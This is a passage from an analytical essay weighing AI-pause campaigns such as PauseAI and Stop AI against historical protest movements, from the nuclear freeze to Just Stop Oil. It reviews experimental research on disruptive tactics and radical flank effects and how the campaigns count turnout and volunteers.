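Wittner thinks the campaign won in the end. Reagan began saying in April 1982 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The next year he told his secretary of state that if "things get hotter and hotter" he might propose to the Soviet leader that they abolish nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, met Western campaigners often and said they had influenced his thinking. By the early 1990s both countries had stopped testing and were reducing their arsenals.

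Griffith (2025), reviewing Stephanie Freeman's *Dreams for a Decade*, thinks such accounts exaggerate. Reagan never accepted a freeze. He deployed hundreds of new missiles in Western Europe, then gave them up in a 1987 treaty that also eliminated Soviet missiles of the same class. A freeze in 1982 would have prevented that deployment, so he would not have had those missiles to trade.

As Griffith says, the treaty was not what the freeze campaign had asked for, but that doesn't explain why Reagan wanted to negotiate at all. In November 1981, he first offered to eliminate the missiles the treaty later covered. That was seven months before the New York rally, but only weeks after huge European marches against the missiles. Harrison guesses that American protests raised the chance of Reagan's change of course by 20 to 40 percentage points and the chance of the treaties by only 5 to 15. That seems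 about right, since the treaties also depended on Gorbachev.

Some narrower gains are easier to credit to campaigners. Cortright (2022) notes in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* that a parallel lobbying campaign helped cut the planned number of MX missiles from 200 to 50, and that Congress eventually stopped paying for nuclear tests. Congress can't negotiate treaties, but it controls the budget, and in both cases organised voters pressed it over spending.

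Forsberg's demand was a conditional pause, like the one Michaël Trazzi wants from AI companies. But a nuclear freeze would have taken almost nothing from ordinary voters, since missiles played no part in their work, and satellites could check compliance by counting silos. AI has no separate peaceful version that a treaty could exempt. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that a system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins, and that software is far easier to pass on than a reactor or a warhead. The 1987 treaty also came seven years after Forsberg published her proposal, which is longer than many AI campaigners think they have.

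### Nuclear power

The campaign against nuclear power relied much more on breaking the law. Local opponents of a plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, first tried hearings, the courts and a town vote. After regulators approved the plant in July 1976, the opponents formed the Clamshell Alliance and began occupying the site. Police arrested 18 people on 1 August and about 180 people three weeks later. On 30 April 1977 more than 2,000 people came and police arrested 1,414 of them, according to *Over 2,000 protesters occupy the Seabrook Nuclear Power Plant construction site*. Many refused bail, so the state had to hold them in National Guard armouries at its own expense. A year later the alliance accepted an offer to protest legally, and about 20,000 people attended.

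The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 then brought the movement many more supporters. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Clamshell Alliance campaigns against Seabrook Nuclear Power Plant, New Hampshire, 1976-1989* reports that one reactor opened in 1990 and the utility cancelled the other. The project cost almost seven times the original estimate and bankrupted its main owner.

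American leaders had once promised as many as 1,000 reactors by the end of the twentieth century. Tom Wellock, a historian at the federal nuclear regulator, gives anti-nuclear protesters much of the credit for preventing this in the Boston Globe's *Legacy of Seabrook nuclear protest debated* (2017). Economic conditions also contributed. Utilities were already cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island as interest rates rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. Still, *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not. The opponents probably achieved more by making reactors slow and expensive to build than by occupying the Seabrook site.

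Campaigners against data centres could raise costs in the same way, but AI companies can move more easily than utilities, which have to generate power within reach of their customers.

The German case supports PauseAI's plan to build an organisation before a crisis. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Angela Merkel's government reversed its recent decision to keep reactors running longer. A commenter on *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy* argued that Germany had a strong environmental movement ready to organise mass protests, while other countries hardly reacted to the same disaster. Germany also had a Green party that was taking votes from Merkel's, and no AI campaign has anything like that yet.

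### The argument that the anti-nuclear movement won too much

In a manifesto quoted in Techdirt's *New Year’s Message* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen blamed excessive caution for the failure to build nuclear power widely, which he called "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". The manifesto also describes slowing AI as "a form of murder", according to 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*.

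When countries built fewer nuclear reactors, they burned more coal and gas, and the air pollution killed people. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) estimate that the slowdown after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide. They warn readers not to take the figure literally, and they could not subtract the harm that accidents at the unbuilt reactors might have caused. But the slowdown also raised the risk of accidents, because utilities kept old reactors, which have more accidents, running past their planned retirement. Abel, who wrote the Boston Globe's report on Seabrook, found environmentalists wondering whether their opposition to nuclear power had increased the use of fossil fuels, though one of the Clamshell Alliance's founders had no regrets.

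Protesters and fossil-fuel companies both contributed to the decline of nuclear power. Makarin and colleagues found that fossil-fuel companies gave more money to American politicians after Chernobyl, and that politicians voted against nuclear power more often when they received more of this money. The anti-nuclear movement therefore had a rich industry on its side, whereas opponents of frontier AI have no ally of that size that would profit from a pause.

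Slow Boring's *The Techno-Optimist's Fallacy* accepts that activists made American nuclear power uneconomic and that this was a mistake, but denies that it shows AI needs no limits. That is correct. A country that was too cautious about reactors can still build them later, though people will have died from pollution in the meantime. The nuclear case is one more reason to prefer a pause that governments can lift over the permanent ban Stop AI wants.

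*Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* uses the same history to dispute the claim, often made by critics, that a long AI pause would require a global police state. It argues that American regulators stalled reactor building for some 45 years through ordinary rules while the rest of the economy kept growing. It adds that the research did not move abroad, since countries that still build reactors use designs from before 1970. But China now finishes reactors in four to six years, so American restraint did not stop others from using existing technology. An American pause on AI might likewise slow new discoveries everywhere and still let rivals catch up.

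### Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil

Roger Hallam and the other founders of Extinction Rebellion made arrest the centre of their strategy in 2018. They hoped so many people would volunteer to be arrested that the police and courts could not cope and ministers would have to negotiate. They wanted the British government to tell the truth about the climate, reach net-zero emissions by 2025 and set up a citizens' assembly. In April 2019 the group's members blocked Waterloo Bridge, Oxford Circus and other places in London for more than a week, and police arrested over 1,100 people.

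On 1 May 2019 the House of Commons declared a climate emergency, and in June Britain adopted a legal target of net zero by 2050. Harrison thinks Extinction Rebellion brought that target forward by one to three years. The government had already asked its climate advisers about such a target in October 2018, before the group first blocked a bridge, and schoolchildren were also striking over the climate in spring 2019. The protesters sped up a process that had already begun, and the target date was 25 years later than they wanted.

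That October, two protesters climbed onto a London Underground train at rush hour, and commuters dragged one of them down. Many members had opposed the plan beforehand. A movement that lets any small group act in its name can't easily prevent actions like this, and Stop AI has the same difficulty.

On 1 January 2023 Extinction Rebellion announced that it would stop using public disruption as its main tactic and would "prioritise attendance over arrest and relationships over roadblocks". It called for 100,000 people to surround parliament in April. The group counted about 60,000 people over four days, and the government ignored its demands. The lawful protest drew many people who would not have risked arrest, but it achieved no more than the roadblocks had.

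Just Stop Oil, Hallam's other group, took the opposite approach. From 2022 its members blocked oil terminals and the M25 motorway and threw soup at the glass over van Gogh's *Sunflowers*. They demanded only that Britain license no new oil and gas projects. Parliament responded by creating new protest offences, and in July 2024 a judge sentenced Hallam to five years in prison for conspiring to disrupt the M25. The Court of Appeal later cut the sentence to four years.

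In March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced an end to its protests, and it held its last march in April. It claimed victory because the new Labour government had promised to issue no new oil and gas licences. But Labour's leaders had condemned the group throughout, and the International Energy Agency had said in 2021 that a route to net zero needed no new oil and gas fields. Labour therefore had respectable reasons for the policy apart from the protests, and the prison sentences given to the group's members are another possible explanation for why it stopped. The group may still have helped by keeping the demand in the news.

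AI campaigners have borrowed directly from these groups. Pull the Plug's citizens' assemblies apply Extinction Rebellion's third demand to AI. But mass arrest requires large numbers of people, and the four arrests outside Anthropic were too few to strain San Francisco's courts. Extinction Rebellion could also tell ministers to act on what their own scientists were already saying, whereas no government's official advisers have told it that superintelligence will probably cause extinction.

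### The Luddites

People who want to dismiss AI campaigners often call them Luddites. The original Luddites, who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, mostly had narrower complaints than the name now implies. Stocking-makers in Nottinghamshire had used knitting frames for generations, but they objected to employers who cut wages, hired untrained workers and used wide frames to make shoddy stockings. In Yorkshire the croppers, skilled men who finished woollen cloth by hand, did oppose a machine itself, the shearing frame, because it would replace them. Mauro Lubrano told Goldman that the Luddites opposed the "unmitigated introduction" of technology, a description that fits the stocking-makers better than the croppers.

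Workers had petitioned parliament without success, and the law forbade them to form unions. When they began smashing frames, the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties and in 1812 made frame-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men, three of them for murdering the mill owner William Horsfall.

The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot", and some Nottinghamshire employers raised wages for a while. But the croppers lost completely, and their trade disappeared within a generation.

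Harrison rejects the label "Luddite" for PauseAI because few of its protesters are defending their own jobs. It better suits the unions and the illustrators on the London march, if it means people who want a say in how employers use machines. They can vote, strike and sue, which the Luddites mostly could not, so they have much less excuse for sabotage. The Luddites' history also supports the fear that violence would make AI a matter for the security services. Britain was then at war with Napoleon's France, and ministers treated the machine-breakers as a threat to national security.

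### Asilomar and cloning

Scientists have sometimes accepted limits on their research without a mass movement. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, in case they created dangerous microbes. Researchers generally complied. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards matched to the risk. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the laboratories it funded, and later relaxed them as the experiments proved safer than feared.

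This pause resembled the one Evan Hubinger hoped scaling policies would produce, with conditions for resuming and rules that a public body took over. But the scientists mostly relied on public grants, which the funder could withdraw, and the biotechnology industry hardly existed. AI companies, by contrast, answer to investors who have already paid for the next model. The scientists' pause also lasted only a few months.

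Many countries banned cloning to produce a child after Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep in 1997. Most people found the idea repugnant, and no large company was relying on it for profits. Such bans do not have to be perfect. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* mentions the Chinese scientist who genetically modified human embryos and was arrested only after babies had been born. The wider restraint on editing embryos survived. If campaigners are right about superintelligence, a ban on building it might not survive a single violation.

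## What research says about disruptive protest

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the 1982 New York rally, so the history of one movement can't show how much its protests achieved. Researchers have tried to get around this by comparing hundreds of campaigns, or by finding nearly random factors that determine who sees or attends a protest. Almost all of their work concerns causes other than AI, mainly civil rights and the climate.

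### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

Stop AI's hope of mobilising 3.5% of Americans comes from work that began with Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008). They compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that major nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, against 26% for violent ones. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome.

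They compiled their list of nonviolent campaigns from the academic literature, checked it against encyclopedias and case studies, and asked experts what was missing. They admit that the list probably contains too many successes, because governments crush some campaigns so early that nobody records them. The violent campaigns came mostly from a database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, which also leaves out rebellions that died out early.

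A bigger problem for AI campaigners is that nearly all the campaigns Stephan and Chenoweth studied wanted to bring down a government, end an occupation or secede. The study left out the American civil rights movement. It also compared unarmed campaigns with armed ones. Blockades and lawful marches are both nonviolent, so the figures are not evidence that Stop AI should prefer blockades.

The 3.5% figure came later, in a 2013 talk by Chenoweth. It refers to the share of the population at a movement's largest single event, not to all its supporters or everyone who ever took part. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls it a description of past movements and warns against treating it as a target. Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 failed with more than 6% of the population taking part, and most successful movements never reached 3.5%.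 Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports a second failure, in Brunei, and a fall in the success rate of civil resistance from 65% in the 1990s to below 34% since 2010.

According to the activist library Commons Library, Chenoweth has also said that the findings may not apply to movements for reform, and that nobody knows whether the rule will hold once people deliberately aim for the threshold. There is good reason to doubt that it applies to AI companies. A dictator falls when soldiers, officials and business leaders stop obeying, whereas OpenAI needs engineers, investors and chips, not the obedience of 12 million Americans. Chenoweth's more recent work with Zoe Marks and Andrew Hocking found that movements can win with very few participants if they target the right elites and set off a cascade of defections. If any of this research applies to AI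 companies, it is probably that finding, which favours persuading employees to leave over holding mass protests.

### Do extreme tactics put people off?

In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments on Americans' reactions to protest, with 3,399 participants in total by Psyciencia's count. Participants read about protesters who behaved either moderately or in ways most people would find harmful or very disruptive, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. Extreme behaviour lowered support for the movement, and in five of the six studies, people's dislike of the behaviour also lowered their support for the cause. In an experiment from an early draft, which used a fictional animal rights group, average support was 3.07 among participants who read about a peaceful march and 2.60 among those who read about a laboratory break-in.

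Feinberg and colleagues suggest that support falls because people judge the action immoral, feel less connected to the protesters and stop identifying with them. This happened even among people who shared the protesters' politics. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Nittle, 2021) describes how conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists after reading that they had blocked a clinic's entrance, a tactic close to the one Stop AI used at OpenAI. Feinberg and colleagues also surveyed 121 activists. All but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they tended to believe that such tactics win popular support.

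James Ozden, who studies protest movements, objects that the experiments in *Feinberg et al., 2020* make everyone read about a protest. In real life, a blockade reaches far more people than a march, so it could win more supporters in total even if it persuades a smaller share of those who hear about it. But if hearing about a blockade reduces support, a larger audience makes the loss worse. To find out whether it does, researchers need a comparison group that reads about no protest.

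Two large experiments on disruptive protest had conflicting results. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, with hypotheses registered in advance. Participants read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport, damage to infrastructure, or no protest. Compared with no protest, extreme actions reduced support for the group, willingness to join the movement and support for climate policies such as a carbon tax, and the reductions were larger for more extreme actions.

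Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from Britain. The study compared 2,573 people who each read one of 100 real news articles about disruptive environmental protests with 649 people who read none.

| Outcome | Without an article | Change after reading one |
|---|---|---|
| Named the environment as a top national problem | 13% | +13 |
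| Supported three environmental policies on average | 47% | +3 |
| Saw themselves as environmentalists | 54% | −5 |

The changes are apparently in percentage points. Concern about climate change and willingness to act did not measurably change. Vandeweerdt asked twelve colleagues whether the gain in policy support mattered more than the loss of identity. Six leaned towards yes, one leaned towards no, and five thought it too uncertain to judge.

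The two studies may have reached different results because they were done in different countries or used different materials. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, note that studies finding harm have mostly tested fictional groups in laboratories, while studies of real groups more often find no harm or some benefit. They suggest that laboratory studies capture people's initial annoyance, which may fade as they get used to the protesters. That would be bad for Stop AI, because most people who hear about a blockade at an AI company will be reacting for the first time, whereas British readers had known about Just Stop Oil for years.

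By contrast, the German study *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* found that concern rose after protests, with no significant evidence of a backlash from any tactic. Protests had the most effect before the public was broadly aware of the consequences of climate change, and public awareness of extinction from AI is at about that stage. However, the study measured concern about a danger, which is easier to raise than support for a treaty.

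Protesters can also become unpopular without damaging their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults. Blockades and spray paint could alienate people from the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that this reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action. Roger Hallam makes much the same distinction when he defends disruption. These results suggest his argument is possible, though the French experiment contradicts it.

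### Attention that protesters can't control

In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) studied newspaper coverage and public opinion over Just Stop Oil's three-year campaign. The group did not turn the public against Britain's net-zero policies. It made new oil and gas licences a more prominent issue, and politicians had to take a position on them. Its effects on repression and on support for climate activism were harder to judge.

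In April 2023, Just Stop Oil's small disruptive protests got more press coverage than Extinction Rebellion's lawful gathering in London, even though the gathering drew hundreds or thousands of times more people than any Just Stop Oil protest. But newspapers filed most articles about Just Stop Oil under civil unrest or crime, and almost as many under tennis as under climate change. The *Daily Mail* used the word "eco-zealots" in about a third of its articles mentioning the group.

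This matters for AI because campaigners say the public already agrees with them but doesn't see the issue as urgent. If the people who agree don't think about AI when they vote, a tactic that makes the issue more prominent could help even if it persuades nobody. But Just Stop Oil could count on readers knowing what oil has to do with the climate, while Stop AI's argument about superintelligence is less familiar, and a reporter with only two sentences for the group has to choose between explaining that argument and describing the chain.

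### The radical flank effect

A group that makes itself unpopular might still help its moderate allies. The *radical flank effect* is the increase or decrease in support for a movement's moderate groups that its more extreme groups cause. Waging Nonviolence (2022) credits the term to the sociologist Herbert Haines, who studied donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. Haines found that white donors gave more to moderate organisations as radical ones became prominent. But radicals may also turn to extreme tactics because moderates are already gaining support, so donation records alone can't establish causation.

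Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the effect in two experiments, one on animal rights with 1,116 people and one on the climate with 1,656. Participants first read about a group whose tactics and aims were randomly set as either moderate or radical. They then all read the same description of a second, moderate group.

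| Rating of the second, moderate group | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support, climate (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for it, climate | 48.9 | 53.1 |
| How radical its tactics seemed, climate | 19.1 | 14.9 |

People saw the moderate group as more reasonable by contrast and identified with it more. Support for it rose by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments, which is small compared with ordinary differences between people. Radical tactics greatly reduced support for the group that used them. In the animal rights experiment, this loss was about four times as large as the moderate group's gain.

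Simpson and colleagues admit that their design favours a positive result, because participants read about the two groups one after the other. Nobody tried to convince participants that the groups were the same, as opponents would in real life. The radical tactics were also much harsher than a sit-in. The animal rights activists poured blood and entrails over delivery trucks, and some advocated violence, while the climate activists threw stones at employees' cars.

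Other experiments have given mixed results. The French study found no benefit for a more moderate climate group. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, describes two experiments that used invented news stories. One tested 485 people in Britain with stories about a campaign for sustainable university catering, and the other tested 455 people in the United States with stories about an anti-fracking movement. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the British experiment, but in the American one its only effect was to lower support for the radicals.

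### Blocking the M25

The best-known test using a real protest is *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024). Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, London's orbital motorway, for a week in November 2022. Social Change Lab, which ran the study, had advance notice and surveyed 1,741 people just before the blockade, then 1,415 of them again afterwards.

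Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The COP27 climate summit was taking place at the same time and could have contributed to the rise, so the researchers also checked whether support had grown most among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. It had, with each extra point of awareness associated with 0.09 extra points of support.

That link explains only part of the rise. Average awareness increased by 0.21 points, so the expected gain in support is

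$$0.21 \times 0.09 \approx 0.02$$

Actual support rose by 0.06 points. If awareness caused the change, the blockade accounts for about a third of the increase, or less than one percentage point of the headline figure. But somebody who followed climate news closely that week might have heard more about both groups. Social Change Lab answers that awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with more support for climate policies, as it probably would have been if general interest in the climate explained everything. That is a fair reply, but it also means that Friends of the Earth gained support while the policies did not.

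The blockade may also have polarised people. There was weak evidence that as people learned about Just Stop Oil, those who already identified with Friends of the Earth tended to support climate policies more, while others tended to support them less.

Mayrhofer and colleagues found a similar split in Germany. They used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments about the moderate group Fridays for Future and the road-blocking group Last Generation. In the month after heavier coverage of Last Generation, articles and comments at left-leaning outlets became more favourable to Fridays for Future, while comments at right-leaning outlets became less favourable. They found no lasting benefit. The result suggests that a radical flank could make it harder for PauseAI to win support across the political mainstream, although people who comment on news sites are hardly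 typical.

### How rain can show that a rally worked

Surveys taken before and after a protest can't separate its effect from that of other events that week. Comparing places with large and small rallies can also be misleading, because conservative counties, for example, hold bigger conservative rallies and would vote Republican anyway.

Andreas Madestam and colleagues solved this with the weather in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013). The Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. Their method works like this:

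1. Take places that were equally likely to have rain on that date, judging by past weather. Chance then decides which of them get wet.
2. Check that rain kept people at home.
3. Compare how the dry and wet places voted at the next election.
4. Divide the difference in votes by the difference in attendance.

In symbols, where *V* is average votes and *A* is average attendance,

$$\text{votes per extra protester} = \frac{V_{\text{dry}} - V_{\text{wet}}}{A_{\text{dry}} - A_{\text{wet}}}$$

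Suppose, using invented numbers, that counties without rain averaged 300 protesters and 21,000 Republican votes, while rainy counties averaged 200 protesters and 20,000 votes. The extra 100 protesters would have produced 1,000 more votes, or ten each. Because rain fell by chance, the two groups of counties should have had the same politics on average before the rally.

The method also requires that rain on that day affected the election, a year and a half later, only through the rallies. Madestam and colleagues checked this partly by looking at rain on other days, which should have made no difference. They estimated that each extra protester brought Republicans roughly seven to fourteen votes in 2010. Local Tea Party groups also grew stronger where the weather had been good on the day of the rallies, and members of Congress from those districts voted more conservatively.

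One weakness is that a storm can cover a whole region, so neighbouring counties aren't really separate trials. Good weather may also improve a rally's coverage and people's mood, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of turnout. Still, this is unusually strong evidence that lawful rallies can change votes. However, the Tea Party had a major party to vote for, which no AI campaign has.

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow used variation in rainfall to estimate that violent protests in 1968 moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans and probably decided that year's presidential election. Activists may knowingly accept this risk. *Legitimacy in the Repertoire of Contention*, based on interviews with Black Lives Matter protesters, found that they worried that riots would damage the movement's image but still thought riots were necessary to get attention.

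Wasow's findings on nonviolent protest are more relevant to Stop AI. Between 1960 and 1972, counties near nonviolent Black-led protests became 1.6% to 2.5% more Democratic in presidential elections. This estimate is less secure because it compares counties over time and does not use rainfall as a natural experiment. Many of those protests broke the law, so a movement can be disruptive without losing public support. But such protests had the most influence when police or white mobs attacked the protesters. Police treated the protesters at OpenAI mildly, which gave the public little reason to side with the protesters.

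### No experiment on AI protest yet

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how protests against AI affect public opinion. *Go Mobilize*, which drew lessons from European protests against genetically modified crops, noted in the movement's first year that no significant research existed. The closest research is two studies of messages.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested warnings about AI on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and warnings about extinction did worst in every demographic group. This supports campaigners who want to start with employment. However, it doesn't show how people react to demonstrations or hunger strikes, which protesters hope will make an abstract danger more believable.

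*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) found in two experiments that people who read a short text about deceptive uses of AI in elections became more willing to support a complete stop to its development. Reading about a concrete harm can therefore increase support for a halt. News of the Hugging Face break-in may have won PauseAI more support than any protest could, but nobody has tested this.

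### Does Stop AI help PauseAI?

Research on radical flanks gives only limited support to the view of PauseAI's Maxime Fournes that disruptive protest taints the whole movement. Most experiments find that such protest helps moderates a little or not at all. None of the experiments described here found that it hurt moderates overall, although right-leaning German commenters did turn against Fridays for Future.

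PauseAI is less likely to gain support from Stop AI's protests than Friends of the Earth was from Just Stop Oil's. Far fewer people know of Stop AI, whereas about 87% of British adults said they had heard of Just Stop Oil even before the M25 blockade, and Friends of the Earth was a household name. If one person in twenty had heard of Stop AI and each of them warmed to PauseAI by 4 points on a 100-point scale, average support would rise by only 0.2 points. Any gain also depends on people telling the groups apart, which is hard when their names are so similar and newspapers call them all "anti-AI".

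PauseAI can improve its chances by stressing the difference in tactics. Simpson and colleagues expect that this would strengthen the contrast, and both PauseAI and PauseAI US already do it.

Politicians may also react differently from the public. In *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed elected Belgian politicians television reports of a demonstration, edited to vary the four qualities in Charles Tilly's test. Large numbers and unity changed the politicians' views most. This supports PauseAI's decision to give up some displays of commitment to draw a bigger crowd, and suggests that arrests and fasts impress politicians less than protesters hope. However, the study didn't test reactions to blockades, so its findings may not apply to them.

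### Does harsh condemnation change what people can say?

Holly Elmore's defenders think that calling AI developers wrongdoers makes milder criticism sound reasonable. This applies the radical flank argument to rhetoric, and no study described here tests it directly.

The nearest evidence comes from Simpson and colleagues, who varied the first group's aims separately from its tactics. In the climate experiment, the group's radical aim was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and its moderate aim was to phase them out of cars and buildings within fifteen years. The radical aim did not make the second group seem less radical or win it more support. If the same holds for AI, Elmore's call for trials and Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban may do little to make a treaty seem moderate. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public pays more attention to what activists do than to what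 they say they want.

Inflammatory rhetoric can also harm a campaign in the same ways as an extreme tactic. Nittle lists it with threats and major disruption among the things people tend to see as immoral. A personal attack on an Anthropic employee could therefore reduce support for Elmore's group without making anyone else look better.

But these experiments measure strangers' opinions a few minutes after they read a page of text. A taboo forms over years, mostly among people who know each other. Elmore wants to change what is respectable among AI researchers and their friends, and if a few hundred of them became embarrassed about their jobs, a survey of the public would not show it. The claim that protest can do this is untested, and the radical flank effect does not prove it.

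### What a decisive study would look like

A good experiment would use real news reports and divide people at random into six groups:

| Group | What its members read about |
|---|---|
| A | No protest |
| B | A lawful PauseAI march |
| C | A Stop AI blockade |
| D | The blockade, then the march |
| E | The same, with PauseAI condemning the blockade |
| F | The march, then a campaigner calling named AI employees wrongdoers |

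Comparing C with A would show whether a blockade helps or harms the demand for a halt. Comparing D with B would test the radical flank effect, E with D would show whether distancing works, and F with B would test the effect of condemnation. Researchers should ask participants whether they support a treaty, whether they support PauseAI, and whether they would write to a politician. They could also measure which views people feel able to voice by asking whether they would be comfortable telling a colleague that AI might cause extinction. They should repeat the questions a month later. Some participants should read the two articles several days apart, since the effect of contrasting them in quick succession may not last.

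The number of people needed in each group depends on the size of the effect, *d*, in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level,

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

Detecting an effect of 0.14, the size Simpson and colleagues found, would take about 800 people per group, or 4,800 in all. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would take nearly 38,000 in all, more than the campaigns could easily pay for. To answer Ozden's objection, the researchers would also have to count how many people each kind of protest reaches in real life and weight the results accordingly.

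Even then, participants would be reading about protests because somebody had asked them to. A field trial would be better. PauseAI could pair similar towns, randomly choose one in each pair for a march, and compare survey results and letters to politicians across the two. It could do this without anyone's permission and without breaking its own rules. Blockades are harder to randomise because Stop AI has few members and AI companies have offices in only a few cities.

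The rain method needs many simultaneous rallies, and PauseAI has held too few marches for it. The walkout of 20 October 2026 took place in several American cities, so researchers could try the method on it if enough places took part and somebody counted the crowds.

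## How the campaigns measure their own results

The campaigns have no experiments to rely on, so they judge themselves mostly by what they can count. Some counts measure effort, such as the number of emails supporters send, and others measure reactions, such as the number of politicians' signatures. Changes in company and government behavior matter most, but a campaign's contribution to them is the hardest to identify.

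| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | How many people will give up an afternoon | Whether anyone in power noticed |
| Volunteer sign-ups | Interest at the moment of signing | How many people go on to do anything |
| Emails sent | That supporters will use the tool | Whether politicians read them |
| Legislators signed up | Who will take a position in public | Whether they would defy their party for it |
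| Press coverage | How many people may have heard of the campaign | What they concluded |
| Company concessions | A change in a company's behaviour | Whether the company would have done it anyway |
| Laws | A change that binds everyone | Who brought it about |

### Counting a crowd

The marches have grown. Da Rui and Fournes recall a handful of people at PauseAI's first protest, in May 2023. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) quotes Joseph Miller as saying "There were just the two of us" at the first British one, outside Google DeepMind's office that year.

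The recent figures are less certain. PauseAI (2026) announced "more than 300" marchers in London that February. ETV Bharat reported roughly 1,000 people at PauseAI UK's march in November, but News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reported "hundreds". Neither outlet explained who had counted.

| Date | Protest | Count | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
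| May 2023 | PauseAI's first | A handful | PauseAI |
| Summer 2025 | PauseAI, London | A few dozen | Transformer |
| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug, London | More than 300; 500 over the whole day | PauseAI; Pull the Plug |
| 21 March 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Michaël Trazzi, the organiser |
| 11 July 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | About 400; "over 200"; "low hundreds" | Financial Express; Hindustan Times; Robin Sloan, who marched |
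| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI UK, London | Roughly 1,000; "hundreds" | ETV Bharat; A News |

In the comments under *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller calls the February figure "highly uncertain" because the crowd was too big to see all at once and people kept arriving and leaving. He tries to report the largest number present at any one time, whereas Pull the Plug's 500 includes everyone who came during the day. He also thinks 150 would slightly underestimate PauseAI's share of the marchers.

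These choices make an enormous difference to the growth rate. The two London marches were 8.7 months apart. If the crowd grew from 300 to 1,000, it doubled about every five months:

$$\frac{8.7}{\log_2(1000/300)} \approx 5$$

If PauseAI's figure of 150 is the starting point, the number doubled about every three months. But if the February figure was 500 and "hundreds" meant 600 in November, doubling would take nearly three years.

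Miller has described the protests as growing exponentially, like AI itself. He also says attendance always depends heavily on how much work goes into organising, and blames a small protest in February 2025 on being too busy to prepare for it. PauseAI UK has since gone from one main organiser to a team, so its turnout may have grown partly because more people were organising, and not only because more of the public feared AI. An independent count, made the same way each time and published with the hours spent on preparation, would help to separate the two causes.

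### What brought in 681 volunteers

PauseAI can count sign-ups more reliably because each one leaves a record. According to a *Guardian* report reposted by Formosa Deportiva, weekly sign-ups doubled to about 100 after the Hugging Face break-in and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. The doubling implies an earlier rate of about 50 a week, which is consistent with da Rui and Fournes's statement in mid-2026 that around 200 people applied each month. Foot wrote in September that "tens of thousands" had signed up within days, which is inconsistent with the weekly counts unless it includes people who only signed a petition or joined a mailing list.

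If sign-ups would otherwise have stayed at 100, Coxon's week brought 581 extra volunteers. PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, which may have led some people to join. But the February march, then the largest AI safety protest anywhere, had no comparable effect, since applications were still at about 200 a month in the summer. Miller credited the news, telling Foot that Coxon's warning had made the message click. Other groups were growing too. The supporter list of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a countryside charity that opposes data centres, grew from 400 to 4,000.

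PauseAI's organising may still have contributed a lot, because without an organisation to join, people alarmed by Coxon would have had nowhere to volunteer. News and organising probably multiply each other's effects, so nobody can sensibly divide the 581 between them.

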